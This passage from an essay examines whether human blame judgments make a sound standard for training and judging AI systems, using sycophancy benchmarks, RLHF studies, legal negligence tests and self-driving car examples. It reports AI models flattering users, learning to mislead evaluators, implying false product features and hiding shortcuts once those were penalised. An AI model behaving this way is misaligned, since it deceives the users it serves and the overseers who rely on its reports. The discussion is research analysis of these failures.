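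Jiang and colleagues reply in a later version of their paper that one can report people's moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has done this in many countries since 1981, and nobody accuses it of imposing the majority's morals. Jiang and colleagues also say that people should not use Delphi as a moral authority.

The comparison with a survey works for some uses of Delphi but not for others. In one of the Delphi experiments, a language model wrote stories one sentence at a time, offering five possible continuations at each step, and Delphi's scores determined which one went into the story. A survey only reports opinions, but here the verdicts controlled what the system did. A verdict used this way works as a rule, and someone has to justify it.

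The two sides also disagree about averaging people's moral judgments. Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which the average of many guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. They consider it a mistake to treat morality this way, because an ox has a weight that anyone can check, and majorities have supported slavery and persecution. Jiang and colleagues answer with a similar example, guesses about the number of marbles in a jar. They take no position on whether moral truths exist, but say that if there are any, averaging many people's judgments might bring us closer to them.

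Even someone who believes in moral truths should not expect averaging to correct blame judgments. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that most people share. If people guess how many beans are in a jar with a hidden false bottom, most will guess too high, and asking a thousand more won't help. Likewise, if knowing about a crash adds two points to everyone's blame rating, the average will also be two points too high.

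### Forum verdicts as a test of flattery

Researchers now use forum verdicts mainly to test models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when the model shouldn't. Sycophancy is easy to detect when a user claims that 1 + 1 = 3, but harder when a user asks whether they treated a friend badly. For such questions, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) took its reference answers from the forum's top comment on each post.

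Cheng and colleagues gave eight models 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had blamed and 2,000 whose authors it had cleared. On average, the models cleared 42% of the authors the forum had blamed. In one post, the author had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The top comment blamed the author, explaining that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o cleared the author and praised the intention to clean up.

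The table shows the errors of four of the models when they could answer only "YTA" or "NTA".

| Model | Cleared an author whom the forum blamed | Blamed an author whom the forum cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45% | 15% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% |

GPT-4o's errors look like flattery, because nearly all of them favour the user. Llama 4 Scout was about equally likely to err in either direction, so its errors do not. Gemini ranks best on the first column alone, but it blamed almost half of the people whom the forum had cleared. Adding a request for direct advice, "even if critical", reduced Llama 4 Scout's wrongful acquittals from 34% to 8% but raised its wrongful convictions from 38% to 77%. The request mostly made the model blame more people, without making it much better at telling the cases apart.

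Cheng and colleagues accept that the verdicts are an imperfect reference. Other writers have criticised the forum both for clearing too many people and for being too harsh. The models were better at spotting fault in posts that mentioned a wife or girlfriend than in posts that mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The researchers interpret this difference as an exaggerated version of a bias in the forum's verdicts. If the forum is too hard on some group, a model that treats that group more fairly will score as sycophantic.

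A later version of the test, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), relies less on the voters being right. It includes pairs of posts about the same conflict, one from the person the forum cleared and one from the other party. A model that clears both people is probably siding with whoever is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reuses 1,000 of these pairs to test whether models behave differently in a chat window than when other software calls them directly.

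The paired accounts are a clear improvement because they test whether the model judges a conflict consistently, rather than whether it agrees with strangers. They would also work for a crash, where a developer could write one report from the car's side and another from the child's. But when the only permitted answers are "YTA" and "NTA", a model that thinks neither party did wrong has to answer "NTA" to both accounts, and the test will count this as flattery.

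### Matching the verdict for the wrong reason

A model can agree with people about nearly every case in a data set while using a different standard. Suppose voters read 1,000 invented stories and blame only the authors who were careless. In 450 stories the author was careless and hurt someone, and in 450 the author was careful and hurt nobody. In another 50 the author was careless but hurt nobody, and in the last 50 the author was careful but hurt someone. A model that blames whoever hurt someone will match the voters in 900 of the 1,000 stories. If a self-driving car company then uses the model to review drives on which its cars passed schools too fast but hurt nobody, the model will flag none of them.

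In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) looked for this kind of mismatch in real models. In their scenario, a physician learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place, and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's character and motives. Wu and Dreher asked five language models to do the same.

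The models ranked the physician's character across the four versions much as people did, but they disagreed about why someone would report a colleague. The table shows, for the models and the smaller group, how much each average rating on a six-point scale rose or fell when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

| Rater | Good character | Wish to help others | Wish to harm the colleague |
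|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud, and their ratings of the physician's sense of duty rose by 2.55 points. They suspected some hostility and did not rate the physician as any kinder, whereas every model's kindness ratings were much higher. People who suspected hostility also rated the physician's character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

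Wu and Dreher studied judgments of character, not blame for harm, and used only one scenario. They also had people and models rate motive and character together, so they cannot show that the judgment of motive came first. But their result matters for blame because, in the Path Model, an observer who thinks an act was intentional then considers the agent's reasons. A language model that assumes kind reasons will agree with people when the reasons are kind, but it may be too lenient toward someone who reports an innocent colleague out of spite.

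Changing the details of a case can expose such differences. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then altered one detail, such as replacing a stranger in danger with a family member. Both the models and a group of 132 people became more willing to break the rule. People responded most to family ties, while most models responded most to an explicit statement of the benefits. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas. An older open model agreed on only 35%, but when the benefits or the victims' suffering became more vivid, its answers shifted more like people's than GPT-4o-mini's did. The comparison with people covered just 20 dilemmas, so the figures for single models are rough, but high agreement on the original cases does not guarantee that a model will respond to changes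 as people do.

A developer can test a model's blame judgments in the same way. If a model blames the Oak Street car, the developer can change the outcome, the car's speed and the company's name one at a time and see whether the verdict changes. A sound judgment of the driving should depend on the car's speed but not on the company's name.

### Penalties as messages

Developers also train models with rewards and penalties, but using blame as the penalty poses a problem. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found that people mostly use rewards and punishments to tell a learner what they want, and expect the learner to work out the message. They do not design the rewards and punishments to produce the right behaviour in a learner who only wants to maximise reward.

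One experimental task was to train a virtual dog to walk home along a path without stepping into a garden. A natural way to teach it is to scold the dog when it enters the garden and praise it when it returns to the path. Suppose scolding is worth −1, praise +2 and arriving home +5. A dog that understands the message will keep to the path, but one that simply maximises its total will step in and out of the garden, gaining a point each time. After six rounds it will have earned 6 points, more than the 5 it would have earned by going straight home.

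An engineer could remove the loophole by making the praise exactly offset the scolding, so that a detour brings no net reward. People tend not to teach this way because they respond to what the learner has just done, without adding up its rewards. For example, they want to encourage a dog that is correcting its mistake.

Blame probably has the same weakness, since people often soften towards someone who apologises. If users take one point from a chatbot for a false statement and give it two for a graceful apology, the chatbot can gain a point by making a false statement and then apologising. Another difficulty arises when a machine treats blame as a penalty to weigh against benefits. Someone who angrily tells a driver never to pass a school at that speed again means that the driver must stop doing it, but a machine that subtracts ten points for the anger may still speed if it scores arriving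 early at eleven.

Blame can still be useful for training. A developer can have the model infer a rule from people's reactions and then follow it, which is closer to what a person does after a rebuke. But the inference can go wrong, especially if the people who blame the car are reacting to the injury and have no particular rule in mind.

### Learning to convince the evaluator

Language models often learn from human approval. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that this training made models of that time more convincing but did not make them correct more often. People had a few minutes to check answers to questions about long texts, or to check computer programs. After the training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24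 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

In the earlier model of blame and harm, this lowers the chance that somebody traces a mistake without making mistakes rarer. Nobody had asked the models to deceive, but convincing errors earned approval, so training made them more common. A penalty that applies only to admitted faults can have a similar effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reported that when a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

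Some bad habits, however, arise before models are trained on human preferences. Cheng and colleagues found that the answers people preferred in existing training data were more soothing and less direct than the ones they rejected, which suggests that sycophancy comes from human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by measuring sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. Most of the sycophancy had appeared by the time the models finished learning to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Training on preferences then increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

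The model OLMo 3 scored 53% on a version of the ELEPHANT test after learning to predict text, 84% after imitating examples and 88% after training on preferences. Developers who correct only the raters may therefore leave most of the problem in place. The bias towards inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in a chatbot version of Llama 3.1 might also come from example answers. But Yang and colleagues do not fully rule out human preferences as a cause, because some example answers may come from other chatbots that had learned from people's ratings.

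### When knowing the outcome helps

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe a case in which evaluators should learn how things turned out, although the experiments on hindsight might suggest that they never should. The researchers trained models as consultants, for example to help customers choose a product in an online shop. Customers who rate the advice straight after the conversation can only guess whether they will be happy with the purchase, and the model can influence that guess. Training on such ratings taught models to give customers false hopes, for instance by implying that a product had a feature it lacked.

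The researchers then simulated what happened after the purchase and collected the rating only once the simulated customer had found out whether the product had the feature. Models trained on these later ratings were more truthful and served real people better, even though all the training feedback came from simulations.

This fits the earlier findings on outcomes. In Baron and Hershey's heart case, participants knew everything the physician knew, so the patient's death gave them no further evidence about the decision. The customer, however, doesn't know what the consultant knows, and learns from the missing feature that the advice was false. The outcome depends little on luck, because a customer who believes a false claim about a product will nearly always be disappointed.

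Driving past a school at a given speed usually ends well but occasionally ends in an injury. If evaluators see a single simulated drive and a child happens to run out, they will tend to judge the speed too harshly, and if no child runs out, they may not criticise it at all. Showing them the results of 10,000 simulated drives at 20 mph and another 10,000 at 15 mph would tell them how dangerous each speed is, provided the simulation is right about how often children run out.

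### Blame or just bad feedback

Only some of this evidence is about blame. The people in Wen and colleagues' study checked whether answers were correct, and the customers in *RLHS* rated advice, but neither group assigned fault for harm. Their mistakes would be a problem under any standard that depends on people who can't fully check the work, including one based on harm. For example, a company that penalised a car for every injury it reported, and had no other way to learn of injuries, would encourage the car not to report them. Google's result is closer to blame because the penalty was for taking shortcuts, but it too is mainly a warning against penalising only what one can see.

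None of these studies trained a model on blame for harm and then counted the harm it did. The forum verdicts are blame judgments, but the tests described above use them to grade already-trained models. Ho and colleagues come closest to studying blame as a training signal, since scolding expresses disapproval, but their learner was a virtual dog whose actions harmed nobody.

An experiment with three copies of the same simulated car could test whether blame ratings are merely noisy or systematically misleading. The first car would learn from people's blame ratings of a large set of drives, and the second from the injuries on those drives. The third would also learn from the injuries, but with random errors added until its training signal was as unreliable as the blame ratings. All three would then drive the same simulated streets. If the first car injured more people than the second but no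 more than the third, noise in the ratings would explain the extra injuries, and collecting more ratings might reduce them. If it injured more people than the third as well, the ratings would be systematically misleading, and collecting more would reinforce the same mistakes.

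## Standards that judge a decision by what was known at the time

If training a machine on blame ratings makes it more dangerous, its developers need another standard. Lawyers and computer scientists have several that judge a decision by what the decision-maker knew, or should have known, at the time. These standards reduce the influence of luck, but most still leave an important question to people who know the outcome.

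### Three legal tests

Negligence law compares a defendant with a reasonable person, an imagined figure who takes ordinary care. In the English case Vaughan v Menlove (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would "chance it". The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had used his honest judgment, but the court held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence.

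This test concerns the danger that existed before the fire, regardless of the fire's size. But jurors have to decide what a reasonable person would have foreseen when they already know about the fire. In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, knowing about the flood distorted people's answers to much the same question.

The Learned Hand formula compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it can be expected to prevent, so a rule-writer can use it before any crash. Slowing from 20 mph to 15 for 200 metres outside a school adds about 7.5 seconds to a journey. Over a million journeys, that is roughly 2,000 hours, or about $40,000 at $20 an hour. If slowing down would prevent even one serious injury to a child over those journeys, it is almost certainly worth the delay. The comparison doesn't depend on who would be blamed, or on whether driving too fast is an act or an omission.

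The formula guards against hindsight only if someone estimates the probability before the injury. In court, jurors have to estimate it afterwards, which was the problem in the Duluth experiment. The formula also ignores who gains and who loses, even though the passengers save the 7.5 seconds while a child on the pavement bears the risk.

Company directors in the United States have stronger protection under the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors made a decision properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it, even if it lost a lot of money. One reason for the rule is that a judge who knows a venture failed may mistake a sensible risk for a reckless one. Courts therefore look mainly at how the directors decided. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), a buyer had offered far more than the market price for Trans Union's shares. The Delaware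 Supreme Court still found the company's directors grossly negligent because they had approved the sale after a two-hour meeting, without studying the terms.

A similar rule for car companies would protect a company that had studied how often children run out near schools before it chose 20 mph, and would expose one that had not, whether its car was on Elm Street or Oak Street. But judges would still decide afterwards how much study was enough, and a company could commission reports just to have them on file. The rule is also too lenient for public safety, because shareholders accept business risks in return for profit and can spread their money across many companies, while the child on Oak Street never agreed to any risk.

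### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies something like the reasonable-person test to machines. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The UK government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this as an existing legal benchmark for human driving. The same standard of fault applies whether or not the driver causes a death, but the penalty depends on the outcome, with a fine for careless driving and up to five years in prison for causing death by careless driving.

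The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains how the government arrived at this standard. The official law reform bodies considered three options: a car as safe as a competent and careful driver, one as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and one safer than the average driver overall. The second is close to the idea behind RSS. The people they consulted agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use. When an earlier government proposed the "competent and careful" option, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard.

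The draft's ten principles say, for example, that cars should predict hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, take particular care around children and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. Most of the principles describe behaviour that an examiner can check without waiting for a crash. Britain's driving test agency has helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing automated lane-keeping systems with a driver good enough to train as an examiner.

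The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to provide enough data, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a car on the road. The government expects cars that behave carefully to make the roads safer overall, an assumption ministers will have to test in the yearly safety reports the Act requires.

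The principles are not yet in force. The UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) gives 9 September 2026 as the deadline for consultation responses. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the government will put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation.

Hindsight could still affect how a car is judged after a collision. The UK government says the principles could help ministers judge whether a car met the standard and whether to impose a sanction. Someone who knows about the child on Oak Street would have to decide whether a careful driver would have expected her. The draft doesn't specify a speed for passing a school, and members of the public who discussed the standard in workshops found it somewhat ambiguous. Regulators could reduce the problem by agreeing with each company,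 before its cars go on the road, how the cars should approach a line of stopped traffic.

### A formula for blameworthiness

Computer scientists have tried to define fault precisely enough for a machine to calculate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what an agent did with everything else it could have done. For an action *a*, an alternative *b* and a particular bad outcome, they first calculate how much likelier *a* made the outcome:

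difference in risk = max(0, probability of the outcome with *a* − probability with *b*)

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness relative to *b* = difference in risk × (N − extra cost of *b*) ÷ N

The extra cost is zero if *b* costs no more than *a*. N is larger than the cost of any option, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any alternative produces.

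Suppose a car passes a school at a speed that creates a 4% risk of hitting a child. Real streets are far less risky, but this figure keeps the numbers readable. The table compares driving at that speed with three alternatives when N is 100.

| Alternative | Remaining risk | Extra cost | Calculation | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down slightly | 3% | 5 | 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| Slow down a lot | 1% | 20 | 0.03 × 0.8 | 0.024 |
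| Take another street | 0% | 60 | 0.04 × 0.4 | 0.016 |

The car's degree of blameworthiness is 0.024. It is the same on Elm Street and Oak Street, because every number in the calculation describes the situation before the child appeared. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call their measure "purely prospective".

The formula also has no built-in omission bias, because doing nothing counts as one of the agent's possible actions. In the earlier example of a car waiting at the kerb, five children were seriously injured per 1,000 cases when the car stayed put, and one van driver was when it pulled out. If the outcome being judged is a serious injury to anyone, and both choices have the same cost, staying put has a blameworthiness of 0.005 − 0.001 = 0.004 and pulling out has a blameworthiness of zero.

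The score depends on which outcome is chosen, however. If the outcome is an injury to the van driver, pulling out scores 0.001 and staying put scores zero. Similarly, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that in the trolley problem, a person who pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death, even if pulling it was the right choice. The formula also scores a 3-point increase in the risk of a scratch the same as a 3-point increase in the risk of death. A designer would therefore have to weight each outcome by its severity before using the formula to choose between actions.

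Someone must also choose N, a choice that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit is somewhat subjective. If N is 1,000 instead of 100, taking another street becomes the alternative that determines the car's blameworthiness, which rises to 0.04 × 0.94, or about 0.038.

Choosing the probabilities is harder. A drunk driver may believe that the risk of a crash is low, and a doctor may not know about a drug's side effects because he never read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge both by the probabilities they should have had. This stops agents from escaping blame through ignorance, but hindsight can bias an investigator who estimates those probabilities after a death, just as it biases jurors. A company could avoid some of this bias by recording its estimates, and the data behind them, before it chooses a speed.

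The formula can also make a group's members look almost blameless. Suppose many fishermen overfish and the stock collapses. If each had good reason to think the others would overfish anyway, he could expect his own restraint to make little difference, so his blameworthiness is low. The group, treated as a single agent, is almost fully blameworthy because it could have saved the stock.

A fleet of cars raises a similar problem. Suppose, more realistically, that each drive past a school at 20 mph has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a child, and that driving at 15 mph would remove the risk. Before allowing for cost, the formula gives a blameworthiness of 0.00001 for one drive. But the company chooses a speed for the whole fleet. Over 100,000 drives at 20 mph, the chance of hitting at least one child is about 63%. A regulator should therefore apply the formula to the company's speed rule, not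 to a single drive.

### Asking raters better questions

A developer who wants human judgments instead of a formula can avoid many of the defects of raw blame by changing the survey in the four ways listed in the table.

| Change | What it reduces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| End the description before the outcome | Outcome bias and hindsight bias | Raters may guess that something went wrong, since somebody is asking |
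| Show the same drive with both endings | Unequal blame for the same conduct | Raters may be too harsh on both, or still prefer harmful inaction |
| State the risk and the precautions taken | Guesses about danger and carelessness | Whoever chooses the figures can influence the answers |
| Ask what the car should do before asking who is at fault | The search for a culprit | Raters may ignore the cost of the option they choose |

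In a survey about Oak Street, raters could first read that a car is approaching a school beside a line of stopped cars. They would also read how often children step out in such places, how badly a car is likely to hurt them at each speed, and how many seconds slowing down would take. Each rater would enter a speed and give a reason. They would read the two endings only after answering, and then rate how much each car was at fault.

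The developer should use the first answer to set the speed and the second to predict how the public will react to a crash. Combining the answers would let knowledge of the outcome influence the choice of speed. The speed question should also come first, because raters who have just read about an injured child might choose a lower speed than they would otherwise think reasonable.

People seem able to answer the first kind of question. In the British workshops, participants readily described careful driving by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, rather than by results. They might still disagree on a number, so a developer should keep the full spread of answers and the reasons for them, not just an average.

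The earlier experiments mostly tested these changes one at a time, so it is unclear how well they work together. Raters should also be unable to change the speed they gave once they know the outcome, because in the flood story, writing down a probability first did little to stop people from revising it.

### How OpenAI justifies limits on its models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, and it introduced the current version in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five values behind the rules: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This is an ex ante test, because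 a consequence that nobody could have foreseen would not count against the model.

None of the five values is to protect OpenAI from blame, but an earlier version stated that aim. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed three goals: to empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain the company's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) shortened the third goal to maintaining its licence to operate. It explained that the goals should help resolve ambiguity in the rules and were not direct instructions to the model. In an unclear case, the risk of bad publicity could therefore have counted against a harmless answer.

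The new list does not show that OpenAI has stopped worrying about lawsuits or its reputation, because a company can have aims that it does not give its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the Spec sets firm limits only where people need protection. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the explanation of the strictest rules now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on privacy and breaking the law. This change may be reasonable, since laws often protect people from harm, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a given limit protects the public or the company.

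The 2025 version had another rule that resembles a defect in human blame. If two of the strictest rules conflicted, the model was to "default to inaction". This is often sensible, because a model can usually act later but may be unable to undo an action. Most of the strictest rules are also prohibitions, which a model can obey by doing nothing, so they should rarely conflict. But if inaction would allow a serious injury, the default favours inaction for the same poor reason that many people do.

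In these documents, OpenAI says how it wants its models to behave, but the company admits that they do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Blame as a target, a constraint or an alarm

There is still a good case for using blame in some way, because designers cannot ask survey questions about problems they have not thought of. Suppose an automated car regularly stops in front of a dropped kerb to let passengers out, so a wheelchair user cannot get onto the pavement. Nobody is hurt, the car's log records a normal stop, and the engineers may never notice. A complaint from the wheelchair user would reveal a norm that was missing from the rules.

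Blame also helps predict whether the public will accept a machine. A careful speed rule for self-driving cars saves nobody if a scandal takes the cars out of use and more dangerous human drivers replace them.

The strongest argument against having experts settle every standard in advance is that the people at risk may have no way to object. The family of the girl on Oak Street did not choose the car's speed, so the company owes them a justification for it, even if their complaint turns out to be mistaken.

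These arguments support listening to blame, but not treating it as the measure of good conduct. The wheelchair user's complaint shows that something needs attention, but the designers still have to work out where the car should stop. The family has standing to complain, but that does not make their verdict correct. A van driver injured because a car was protecting a child would have the same standing to object to the opposite policy.

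Public acceptance can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. The British consultation describes research by DG Cities, which found that a standard higher than careful and competent driving could greatly increase support for automated cars. But DG Cities also found that messages about the cars' safety features worked better than messages about human error. A company could therefore raise public support by changing its advertising, without changing how its cars drive.

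The role of blame matters a great deal in the example of the car at the kerb, where expected blame per 1,000 cases was 0.9 for pulling out and 0.5 for staying put.

| Role of blame | Rule | Choice | Injuries per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Minimise expected blame | Stay put | 5 |
| Strict constraint | Minimise injuries, but keep expected blame below 0.7 | Stay put | 5 |
| Loose constraint | Minimise injuries, but keep expected blame below 1 | Pull out | 1 |
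| Alarm | Minimise injuries, and review the policy when people complain | Pull out | 1 |

A constraint makes no difference until its limit is low enough to rule out the safest choice, and then it causes additional injuries. Accepting those injuries may sometimes be justified for a while. If one injured van driver would get the whole fleet banned, and the fleet prevents many other injuries, the company might reasonably keep its cars at the kerb until it has explained the policy to the public. But companies have an incentive to exaggerate the risk of a ban. A company that uses such a constraint should have to publish how many injuries it expects the constraint to cause, which here is four per 1,000 cases.

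Using complaints to trigger a review, but not to decide its outcome, keeps most of the benefits of blame with less risk. The reviewers decide what to change by looking at what the company knew, what else it could have done and what downsides each option would have had. They then owe the person who complained an answer with reasons. OpenAI already does part of this, since it lists confusing cases and failures reported by the public among the usual reasons for revising its Model Spec. The British regulator may similarly use the safety principles when it decides whether to investigate an incident.

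Complaints can still be an unreliable alarm. An unpopular company may attract so many that the serious ones get lost, and nobody will complain about the drive down Elm Street or about a child whom a waiting car could have protected. Companies therefore also need to review drives chosen at random. If one drive in 100 past a school is too fast, a random sample of 500 such drives should include about five that were too fast, even if none of those five hurt anyone.
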